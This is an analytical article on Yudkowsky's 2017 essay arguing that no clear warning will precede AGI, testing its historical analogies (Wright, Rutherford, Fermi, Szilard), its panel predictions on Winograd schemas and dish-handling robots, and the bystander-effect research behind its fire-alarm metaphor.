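# "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence": Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, its historical analogies and the replies to it

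## What does the essay argue?

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" in October 2017 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the small nonprofit where he was a senior researcher. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do, though definitions vary. Yudkowsky argues that no clear, agreed signal will come before AGI, so people who wait for one before preparing will start too late.

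Yudkowsky is self-taught and attended neither high school nor college. In MIRI's *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, the transcript of a podcast conversation with the neuroscientist Sam Harris, he calls himself a decision theorist. He says other people would say he works on AI, particularly on making very capable systems do a specific thing without destroying the world in the process. He calls this work alignment, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The aim can be modest (an AI that cures Alzheimer's disease and leaves the rest of the world alone) or grand (an AI that brings about a good future for everyone). Either way, the builders have to get a chosen goal into the system and keep it there, which Yudkowsky thinks is technically hard. He also thinks an AGI with a random goal would ruin the future, so he believes researchers need to solve alignment before AGI arrives.

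When the essay appeared in 2017, the large language models behind today's chatbots did not exist yet. In *Creating Human-Level AI*, a conference talk that January, Bengio (2017) listed recent breakthroughs by deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) in speech recognition, computer vision, machine translation and games such as Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players, and Yudkowsky had lost money betting that it wouldn't.

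### Waiting for a sign

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that nobody can do useful alignment work today because AGI is a long way off. He thinks this argument commits people to waiting for some unspecified event that shows AGI is near and starting then, a plan they rarely spell out. He cites three research agendas from the preceding years as evidence that there was already work to do. He suggests that anyone who thought those agendas worthless should spend two hours by the clock looking for something better before saying that there is nothing.

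Yudkowsky points out that an ordinary fire alarm is poor evidence of fire. He cannot recall a single time when he left a building because of an alarm and there was a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is much better evidence, yet people in a group will sit and look at smoke, as in a well-known 1968 experiment he cites, and then file out when an alarm rings. His explanation is that the alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. A fire alarm for AGI would be a signal, short of AGI itself, that created the same kind of common knowledge.

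The essay's title covers two claims. The first, about forecasting, is that nothing short of AGI will let people tell that it is ten, five or two years away. The second, about social permission, is that nothing will get people to agree openly that the time to act has come. Yudkowsky gives five reasons against waiting, most of them about forecasting.

### From aliens to better tools

The first reason to start preparing now doesn't depend on a forecast. Yudkowsky takes it from Russell: if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who had worked out that preparations should begin later would have a schedule showing what to start and how long before the landing. Yudkowsky infers that a person without one is procrastinating. He adds a point about missing moods from the economist Bryan Caplan. Anyone who believed humanity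 could do nothing to prepare for the aliens should find that alarming, yet the people who say this about AGI seem quite relaxed.

The argument from the alien parable would hold even if the rest of the essay were wrong, because it applies even when everyone knows the arrival date. But it doesn't settle how much work to do thirty years ahead. A person could accept the parable and still think that a year of work close to the landing, with better knowledge of the aliens, is worth ten years of work now.

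Yudkowsky says that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi each thought his own achievement impossible or decades away only two or three years before he pulled it off. He argues that "fifty years away" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the achievement is fifty years away or two. Such estimates are sometimes right, as when people said the same about flight while it really was decades off, but the feeling behind them carries little information. Hindsight hides this because historians pick out the signs that turned out to matter. People at the time heard enthusiasts and sober scientists repeating much the same lines they had used for decades, and would have found it very hard to pick out a forecaster who had the date right.

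His third reason is that progress depends on peak rather than average knowledge. The date of an invention depends on the people who know the most and have the best ideas, while nearly everyone else judges how far off it is by what they themselves know. To be sure that AGI is decades away, you would need to know which advances are missing and how hard each one is to make, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has that kind of insight until the work is nearly done. He allows for confident predictions one or two years out, but rarely more. He accepts that this argument applies equally to outsiders who feel that AGI is close and those who feel it is far, and says that neither he nor anyone else can forecast the date.

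The fourth reason is that future researchers will have better tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years ago it would have taken the whole research community to do what one computer science graduate student can now do with neural networks in a week. The most common answer was five, which matched his own impression. The poll was informal and he didn't know the respondents' credentials, but it seems right that the work has become much easier. When the head of a laboratory writes that the public has no idea how much painful tuning today's systems need, the complaint describes tools that will be obsolete in a few years. Yudkowsky sees the same complaint in the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933. The complaint will also stay true until AGI arrives, because companies pay frontier engineers to do whatever is still hard.

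### The panel question

Yudkowsky's fifth reason is that he thinks most claims about AGI being near or far off aren't based on any model of progress. His only evidence is a survey in which a change of wording moved researchers' forecasts by decades, and a story about a conference.

Yudkowsky doesn't name the conference, but it was probably the one at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a panel on human-level AI with Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and five others, and Yudkowsky is in the group photograph. By his account, most of the luminaries on stage agreed that AGI was obviously very far off, while two kept quiet. In the question period, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

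After a silence, two panellists answered, much more tentatively than when they had said that AGI was decades away. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a language test on which programs had recently scored 50 to 60%, and was quite confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90% within two years. Yudkowsky adds that Hassabis was in the room, and everyone knew he would have DeepMind do whatever they named if it wasn't hard enough.

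Yudkowsky cares more about the silence that followed his question than about the answers. He argues that anyone whose model of AI progress is good enough to rule things out for ten years should readily be able to name a few much less impressive feats that it rules out for two. This is a fair challenge, but perhaps less damning than he makes it sound. He asked for the *least* impressive impossible feat, which requires finding the exact limit of what is feasible. Naming something well beyond that limit is much easier, and someone might have good reasons to think AGI needs many more discoveries while having no idea which small feat the next two years would bring.

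Both panellists were right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains the test. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Guessing gets 50% right, and people get close to 100%. In a formal contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance.

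Yudkowsky reports a surprise breakthrough a few months after the panel, and a colleague found a paper from about that time with a score of up to 70%. That score presumably came from a smaller or easier set of questions, because *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the standard set, 57.1%, to 2018. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a program reached 72.5% in May 2019. In June another scored 89.0% on WNLI, a variant of the test, and in November a third scored 90.1% on the standard set. If the panel took place in January 2017, the two years ended in January 2019, and the prediction held by about five months.

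That is a narrow win, and the pace of progress somewhat supports Yudkowsky's argument. In 2018 the leading systems on WNLI did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. A year later, systems had nearly solved the test, so anyone relying on the scores for warning would have had about a year to react.

The dishwasher prediction has held up far better. On 27 January 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*), the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot emptying a dishwasher, stacking the dishes in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports 61 actions in four minutes with no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the dishes were plastic and that Figure gave no error rates or number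 of attempts. The panellist had specified "without breaking them", and the video doesn't show whether the robot can handle breakable dishes.

Robots for sale or hire were further behind. In *Home robots can already walk* (July 2026), Vargas judged that the hands had become impressive but that the robots still lacked reliable autonomy for everyday chores. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described a San Francisco trial that August, in which the startup Tau Robotics rented out humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour, and cited experts who expected wider adoption to take years. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) reported that people at Tau's headquarters were steering the robots remotely, and the low price helped the company collect training footage. By November the robots could vacuum and mop without a human operator, but one left taps dripping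 and knocked things over during a test visit summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

Progress in robotics may be speeding up. Benjie Holson, who set a series of household challenges for robots, told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them within three months. He had expected the hardest to take a year or more.

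### When would the sceptics be convinced?

Several leading scientists, Yudkowsky says, have already published their criteria for a fire alarm without meaning to. He takes the reasons they give in popular articles for thinking AGI is distant (he doesn't name the articles) and turns each one round. They will believe AGI is imminent when:

- they personally see how to build it with the tools they have;
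- their own work no longer feels difficult;
- an AI strikes them as smart in conversation, in ways that still seem magical to them and not like something they know how to engineer.

Yudkowsky argues that none of these signs would leave any time to prepare. Somebody at the leading project will see how to build AGI before the typical expert does, so AGI may well exist by the time the typical expert sees it. Work at the frontier always feels difficult, because it consists of the problems that are still hard. And Yudkowsky thought that an AI that impressed specialists across the board in open conversation would already be an AGI.

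The conversation criterion has held up the least well. In 2017 it was reasonable to expect fluent conversation and AGI to arrive together. Chatbots now talk well enough to impress many people, including specialists, but whether they count as AGI depends on which definition is used.

### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and cheap tricks

AI enthusiasts often complain that once a machine can do something, critics stop calling it intelligence. Yudkowsky, who doesn't count himself among the enthusiasts, thinks the critics have a point, because nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task requires or how easy it is to cheat at. The first impressive-sounding feats that machines achieve will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated, an effect he calls adverse selection. If a program did something striking in 1974, the likeliest explanation was a trick specific to that task, not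 highly capable AI.

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that hardly carried over to anything else, though some people had expected that a computer would need real progress toward general intelligence to win the world championship. Researchers mainly learned that a computer can play chess at that level without general methods.

Winograd schemas had a similar outcome, although their inventor designed them to be hard to game. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the test's creators by email in 2011 that it would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, concede that he was right and that solving schemas is not a proxy for common sense.

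Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo differently. He concluded from the paper on its design that DeepMind had applied fairly general techniques to the special case of Go, and that the human brain's learning abilities were easier to match than he had thought. DeepMind's later work supports him. The company stopped training on human games and removed the hand-built Go features, and the resulting system, AlphaZero, learned both Go and chess with one architecture.

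But Yudkowsky could not date AGI even from a sign he took seriously, a computer becoming Go champion. If we could watch a thousand Earths develop AI, he writes, we might find that a computer Go champion reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have only one Earth and so no such statistics. Anyone who doubts that the Go result means AGI is close can reply that Go turned out to be easier than people thought, and that kind of reply has been correct many times before. The forecasting problem therefore makes the social one worse, because a feat that informed people can explain away is a poor basis for common knowledge.

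### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky argues that even a big shock would not convince everyone, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. He imagines a country so careless that it protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored as plain text. Even after thieves expose a hundred million of them, he says, the country will not fix the problem properly, because a country able to react well to the leak would never have set things up that way. In his view, institutions that get most things right and slip at one or two steps can learn when prodded. Those that fail in many ways at once will fail at responding too, and he puts the public debate about AI in that group.

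This law is hard to test because Yudkowsky offers no independent way to tell in advance whether a system is mostly competent. Airlines and regulators made flying much safer by learning from one crash after another. That seems to be a counterexample, but a defender of the law could reply that aviation must have been mostly competent to begin with.

Yudkowsky also cites donor behavior from MIRI's early years, when it was short of money. People who had donated the previous year tended to donate again, while those who had planned to donate "next year" were quite often still putting it off. He expects researchers who intend to take up alignment later to keep postponing it too. He advises them to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they can, do some work on it, and post it publicly, so that they feel suitably embarrassed if it looks as though nobody really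 tried.

### What he claims and what he grants

Near the end, Yudkowsky proposes a test for readers who feel that timelines are too uncertain to act on. A reader might think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years, but find this too shaky a basis for some policy P. Yudkowsky asks this reader to imagine that everyone on Earth holds the same estimate and agrees that P is the right response. If P then feels comfortable, even though the odds haven't changed, the reader's hesitation came from being out of step with other people rather than from the odds.

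The test probably does detect fear of looking silly, but it can also give false positives, because many policies only work if others join in. A country that halts its AI research may achieve very little alone but a lot if every other country halts too, so a person who never had that fear can sensibly feel better about P in the imagined world. The test works much better for a researcher deciding whether to spend a few hours a week on alignment.

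The essay's thesis is narrower than its title. Yudkowsky denies only that there will be a sign, short of a running AGI, that everybody recognises and that frees people from worrying about whether they are acting too early. He grants that there may be other signs, such as a flood of papers in which machines manage one frightening cognitive feat after another, until sober people venture that AGI might be only fifteen years away. Very near the end, the signs might become so blatant that saying "ten years" is respectable, though he expects prominent researchers to go on disputing it even then. He also sees a significant chance that there will be almost no outward sign, as with the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. When MIRI announced the essay in its newsletter, it quoted his guess that we will stay in "our present epistemic state until very near the end".

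The essay's forecasting claim and its social claim are separate, and either could be false while the other is true. A good forecast might exist and persuade nobody. An alarm might also work without a good forecast. By Yudkowsky's own account, a building's fire alarm is weak evidence of fire, but people act on it because they have already agreed what it means. The arguments from history, peak knowledge, future tools and missing models all concern forecasting, so they can't by themselves rule out an alarm of this kind. Governments could agree today to treat some more or less arbitrary milestone as the alarm. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has described such an alarm and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and which projects should wait for it, and that if somebody did, the next person to try would say something completely different. He adds that even if the world did agree on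 an alarm and it went off, alignment would by then no longer be a neglected problem, and anyone who had waited for it would be arriving "sadly late to help".

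## Did Wright, Rutherford and Fermi fail to see it coming?

Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi all said something close to what Yudkowsky reports in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, but the details change what each case can prove.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wright himself is the source for his remark. On 5 November 1908, accepting a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris, he admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. He added that the mistake had shocked him so much that he had refrained from all prediction since. He was telling an admiring audience about his own error, so he may have chosen the round number for effect.

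Kelly (1943), *The Wright Brothers*, gives a different number. Orville authorised the biography and read the manuscript to correct mistakes. In it, Wilbur declared on the way home from the Kitty Hawk testing ground in August 1901, "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" He may have said both things, though "a thousand years" sounds more like a tired man giving up than a forecast.

Kelly's account of that summer explains the mood. The brothers' second glider had the deeply curved wings that the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal recommended, but it glided worse than their first. Twisting the wings to keep the machine level usually worked, but sometimes it did nothing or lowered the wing it should have raised. They began to suspect that the published tables of air pressure were wrong, which left them with no data they trusted for designing wings. Orville built a small wind tunnel out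 of an old box. By Christmas the brothers had tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a better tunnel, and their 1902 glider, designed from the results, was about twice as efficient as any before it.

This fits Yudkowsky's description well. Wright couldn't see how to do it, and a large part of what he was missing turned up within four months. But he made the remark at a low point, so it is weak evidence of what he expected by the end of 1902, when the brothers had made more than a thousand glides in the new machine and a powered flight was a year away.

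Wright had not refrained from prediction either. On 1 January 1908, ten months before the Paris speech, he told his friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, that he still thought an independent solution of the flying problem would take "at least five years" (Wright, 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*). He mocked French rivals who had promised two years earlier to outdo the Wrights within three months, and the Voisin brothers, who had offered to bet that they could draw his machine to scale. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a circular kilometre near Paris in a Voisin biplane.

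Whether Farman refuted Wright depends on what counts as a solution. Farman had no way to control the roll of his aircraft and skidded round the turn on the rudder, which Wright would hardly have accepted. Wright also didn't say when the five years began. And from August 1908 he was flying in public in France, where rivals could copy what they saw, so nobody could test the forecast over the full five years. It still looks overconfident, but Wright's mistake was different from the one he made in 1901. By 1908 he knew how to fly but underestimated how quickly others were catching up.

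### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Press reports agree that he used the word "moonshine" but differ on what he applied it to. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes a version from the New York papers in which he applied it to the idea that anyone could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in the journal *Nature*, does not have this qualification and describes hopes of getting power from transmuting atoms as "the merest moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a cabled report in the Otago Daily Times in Rutherford's native New Zealand, has him saying that experiments had already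 proved the hopes to be moonshine.

The New York version is a true statement about 1933. The year before, two physicists in Rutherford's laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit a nucleus, so the experiment used far more energy than it produced.

Rutherford's most careful wording doesn't excuse him. Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) reprints a passage in which he says of commercial atomic energy that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". But he wasn't consistent. According to Badash and colleagues, around 1930 he privately told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's security. In a lecture in January 1936 he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce slow ones in quantity with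 little energy, which was a good description of what was still missing.

Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was dismissing net energy from atomic *fission*, but Rutherford died in 1937, before fission was discovered. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found only in December 1938 that uranium breaks into much lighter elements when neutrons hit it. This error changes the lesson. Rutherford was judging the energy balance of the methods he knew, and he was right about those. The optimists were counting on better versions of the same methods, and Badash and colleagues conclude that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. So even with a sound judgement of every known route, people could infer almost nothing about when nuclear energy would arrive. That supports the forecasting claim better than Yudkowsky's own reading of the remark as a complaint about hard work.

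Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read the newspaper report in London, and it set him thinking. By his own account, he was crossing a street when he thought of a possible way around Rutherford's objection. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough lump of it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each splitting nucleus go on to split others. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He wanted £2,000 to test the elements one by one, but the chemist he asked for help couldn't raise it. His first candidate, beryllium, didn't work, and neither did indium.

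On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction he needed. Szilard heard about it in January 1939 and cabled London on the 26th to cancel his letter.

Szilard's case may be the best historical support for Yudkowsky's argument, though he doesn't use it in the essay. Szilard had believed in the chain reaction for five years and had good reason to watch for it, yet he gave up in the same month as the discovery that made it possible. The evidence is also firmer than for Wright or Fermi, because it comes from dated letters rather than stories told years later.

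### Fermi's 10 per cent

Fermi had just moved from Italy to Columbia University when the news of fission arrived. Szilard feared a German bomb and wanted physicists to keep further results secret. He asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi so. A few days later, around the end of January 1939, Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!"

The two of them went to Fermi's office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits, and then of course somebody could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked how remote. "10 per cent", said Fermi. Rabi replied that this wasn't remote if it might kill them. If he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him that chance of dying, he would get excited about it. (Rabi had himself sided with Rutherford in 1933.)

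The whole account of the exchange comes from Szilard, who recorded it on tape some twenty years later. Yudkowsky takes it to mean that Fermi was 90% confident a uranium chain reaction was impossible. The arithmetic is reasonable, but Fermi's doubt was about whether fission releases neutrons, which nobody had yet measured. It's also unclear how much of Fermi's "Nuts!" was about physics, since Szilard's message had covered both the chain reaction and the need for secrecy. Badash and colleagues treat the word mainly as a reply to the secrecy proposal.

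The doubt about neutrons lasted roughly a month. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them in one afternoon, using a rented gram of radium and a block of beryllium. Fermi also found them, with a different experiment. He went on to build the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago, which ran on 2 December 1942. That was nearly four years after the remark, though Yudkowsky gives the gap as three years.

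Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off. He admits that he didn't keep the citation, and no source has turned up. Badash and colleagues collected four decades of physicists' remarks on atomic energy and didn't include this one, although their survey stops at the end of 1939. The argument shouldn't rely on the remark until someone finds a source.

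The rest of 1939 is arguably a better test of the forecasting claim than the 10% estimate. A Washington newspaper reported fission on its front page on 28 January, but told readers that the finding had no present significance as a practical source of power. Niels Bohr argued in April that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. Badash and colleagues find that nuclear physicists generally thought an application was so distant that the next generation would have to build it. Six years before Hiroshima, then, experts had seen smoke, in Yudkowsky's sense, and recognised it as important, but still got the timing badly wrong.

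### Was 10% a mistake?

Yudkowsky had already raised Fermi's estimate in 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum he founded. He asked readers what clever technical argument Fermi could have had that Szilard and Rabi had missed, and he evidently thought there was none.

Yudkowsky's critics answered that Fermi's 10% estimate was fair before the measurement. Nothing known at the time guaranteed that fission would release neutrons, and Fermi was already planning an experiment to test it. One critic pointed out that a chain reaction could easily have been impossible, because uranium-235 is the only naturally abundant isotope that can sustain one, and if it decayed somewhat faster there would be none left in the ground. They added that Fermi changed his mind quickly once experiments detected the neutrons.

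Yudkowsky thought the skeptics were treating a lack of proof as evidence against a chain reaction. Nobody would have demonstrated one by January 1939 even if chain reactions were possible. The fact that uranium ore doesn't explode by itself was also weak evidence, because people deliberately create conditions that nature doesn't. But one reader noted that there was little basis for confidence in success either, since a working chain reaction depended on facts that nobody had yet measured.

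Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, offered a third view. He didn't think Fermi's estimate of one in ten was so bad, but he faulted a rule he saw Fermi following, that a scientist shouldn't think about something until he is ready to do experiments on it.

Vassar seems closest to the truth. The 10% figure does look low for neutrons alone, because Szilard had a physical argument that the fragments of a split uranium nucleus would be too heavy for their electric charge and so would have to shed neutrons. The figure is much easier to defend for a working chain reaction. Fermi later recalled that, with natural uranium and graphite, each generation of neutrons could be at best about 1.1 times as large as the last, and anything below 1 meant failure. The early measurements could be off by about 35%, so they couldn't settle the question. One surprise also doesn't show that the odds were wrong,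 because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen.

Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard as saying that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about how to act with a war coming. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Rabi didn't dispute Fermi's 10% estimate either, but he thought it was too high to ignore. The story is therefore weak evidence that experts can't forecast, and better evidence that a respected scientist can state a serious risk and then act as if it were negligible.

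Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares repeated the charge in 2025 in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They again ask "on what physical argument" Fermi dismissed the idea of a chain reaction. But they go straight from Szilard's street crossing in 1933 to the "Nuts!" conversation, describe Hitler as Germany's "new chancellor", and leave out the discovery of fission in between. A reader would think Fermi had dismissed chain reactions in general, when he had dismissed one particular guess about uranium. They also write that Fermi lost the argument over publishing. He first agreed to hold the results back, then insisted on publishing once a French group had done so. The head of his department took his side that spring, and those who wanted secrecy did not prevail until 1940.

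In a footnote they complain that people defend Fermi by "inventing reasons", such as the fact that the Earth hasn't already blown up. Fermi didn't argue this, but a similar argument dates from 1939 and wasn't an excuse made up afterwards. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission and named it, concluded from the existence of uranium deposits that there couldn't be enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He was wrong, and a year later he helped to show that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235.

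### What can the cases prove?

The way Yudkowsky chose the cases is a bigger problem than any of these details. He picked them because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. To find that out, somebody would have to collect every occasion on which a leading researcher said "decades" and see how each one turned out.

Many other forecasts have predicted a technology too early. Fusion power has been forecast to be about thirty years away since the middle of the twentieth century, though its advocates reply that the funding those forecasts assumed never arrived. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reader in MetaFilter's discussion thread on the essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), objected that AI had had "the exact opposite problem", because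 it had been said to be ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive.

Some people also anticipated nuclear energy early. The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives, possibly just waiting for a detonator. H. G. Wells, in a novel he wrote in 1913, set a war with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after such bombs were actually used. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that atomic energy might come soon or might take a century, but would certainly come. His forecast closely matches Yudkowsky's guess that the best forecasters of the past said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades".

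Yudkowsky answers the selection problem by arguing that people say "fifty years" whether or not it is true. To judge how much such a forecast tells us, we would need to know how often experts say "decades" when a technology is decades away, and how often they say it when the technology is two years away. If those rates were, say, 90% and 30%, hearing "decades" should still triple the odds that the technology is far off. The Wright and Fermi examples show only that experts sometimes say "decades" when a technology is two years away.

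Suppose somebody rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and after a hundred failures it is still 20. If inventions arrive like this, Yudkowsky is right that no sign comes first, because a player two rolls from success has the same evidence as a player fifty rolls away. But a player who says "about twenty more" just before the 1 appears has still made the right forecast, so missing the date of an invention wouldn't show that the forecasters reasoned badly.

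In research nobody knows the odds on the die either, and this changes the result. Suppose the player is equally likely to have an easy die, which succeeds on 1 roll in 20, or a hard one, which succeeds on 1 in 200. The expected wait starts at 110 rolls, the average of 20 and 200. Twenty straight failures would happen about 36% of the time with the easy die and about 90% with the hard one, so after seeing them the player should be about 72% sure of having the hard die. The expected wait rises to about 149 more rolls. The failures are therefore evidence that success is far away, though there is still a 28% chance that the player has the easy die.

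A project with a known list of remaining steps is different again, because each finished step brings the date closer. Fermi's group had reached this stage by the time of Pearl Harbor. A large test pile at Columbia had scored 0.87, and a chain reaction needs at least 1. They knew to look for the missing 0.13 in the metal cans around the uranium, which absorbed neutrons, and in impurities in the uranium and graphite. The few people who knew the number could then have made a decent forecast about a year ahead. That fits the year or two of foresight that Yudkowsky allows.

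In 2017 nobody had such a list for AGI. But the mathematician Sarah Constantin, replying to the essay, still saw reason to think that some steps were missing. She suspected that AGI would need new theoretical breakthroughs, something closer to concepts and models than the pattern recognition of neural networks. She couldn't say how long that would take, but she was confident that nobody would get to AGI within five to ten years, a period that ends in 2027, using only ideas already in print in 2017. If she was right about what was missing, a lack of visible progress on it was at least weak evidence against a near date, though it couldn't establish a distant one.

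## Do people need a fire alarm before they act?

Yudkowsky claims that fear of looking foolish keeps people in a smoky room until an alarm makes it acceptable to leave. This claim rests more on psychology than on history. Experiments support the idea that people act more slowly around others, though perhaps not for the reason he gives. They give much less support to the idea that an alarm solves the problem.

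### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, invited male students to an interview about life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the experimenters blew whitish artificial smoke through a vent in the wall. They allowed six minutes after a student first noticed the smoke, and by the end it was thick enough to obscure his view.

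Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 went to report the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors instructed to show no concern, and only one of the ten reported it. The remaining 24 sat in eight groups of three, and somebody reported the smoke in only three of the groups.

The eight groups of three, which included no actors, matter most for Yudkowsky's argument. A student who defers to two calm actors may be behaving sensibly, since they seem to have looked at the same smoke and decided it was harmless. If each member of the groups of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a lone student (75%), someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups, but someone did so in only 38%.

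Students who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had looked to the others to judge the smoke, found them calm, and decided it was harmless. The others looked calm partly because they too were checking how everyone else reacted. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

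Yudkowsky uses the same term for something slightly different. In his version, the students suspect a fire but hide their suspicion so as not to look panicky. The difference matters for AI because permission to act only helps people who already want to act. If other people's calm has persuaded someone that there is no danger, he won't leave just because he is told that nobody will laugh at him. The students' own accounts favour Latané and Darley's version, but they are weak evidence. The students also insisted that they had paid little attention to the others, which can't be right, and a student who stayed out of embarrassment might well not admit it.

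Another experiment by the same pair fits neither explanation. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure. Everyone who thought they alone could hear it helped, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were listening. The students couldn't see the others, so they couldn't take calm faces as a sign that nothing was wrong, and they had little reason to fear embarrassment. Darley and Latané attributed the result to each person feeling less responsible. An alarm might make that problem worse, because each person would know that everyone else had heard it and could assume that somebody else was dealing with the emergency.

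Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. The drop from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment is about 1.8 on the same scale, so that famous result is far from typical. The effect was weaker with ordinary bystanders than with passive actors. It was also weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, which Fischer and colleagues think is because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly. These studies looked at helping others, which isn't quite the same as saving yourself. But if the pattern carries over to AI, people should gradually become more likely to act as the evidence of danger gets clearer, even without a single alarm.

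### What happens when the alarm rings

Yudkowsky writes that people "have no trouble reacting" to fire alarms. Latané and Darley's experiment can't support this claim because it had no alarm.

Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, did test an alarm. They gave 150 people a dull picture-matching task and set off a siren with flashing lights ten minutes in. Some participants were alone, and others had a companion who secretly worked for the experimenters and either glanced at the alarm and carried on or walked out. Half of the participants were in a real laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. The table covers only the real laboratory, with numbers calculated from the odds that Kinateder and Warren report.

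| Company in the room | Reported the smoke (Latané and Darley) | Left on hearing the alarm (Kinateder and Warren) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 of 24 | 17 of 25 |
| Passive actors (two for smoke, one for the alarm) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 25 |
| An actor who leaves | – | 23 of 25 |
| Two other ordinary participants | 3 of 8 groups | – |

With a passive companion, who had been told to ignore the siren and to shrug if asked about it, the alarm worked about as badly as the smoke. This is the most direct evidence against Yudkowsky's account of alarms, but the study omitted the important case of ordinary participants sitting together, who might have looked at each other and left. One commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong copy of a long reply to Yudkowsky, expected them to do so.

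Katja Grace (2021), who had run the survey of AI researchers that Yudkowsky cites, replied to this argument. She coined the term "fear shame" for the expectation that others will judge us for looking afraid. She tentatively accepts that it suppresses caution but denies that alarms remove it. Her main evidence is a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rings. The person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stay where they are. In another video, people hear an alarm and wait, some getting visibly nervous, until someone tells them what to do. She also cites a month's worth of tweets about ignored alarms and a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

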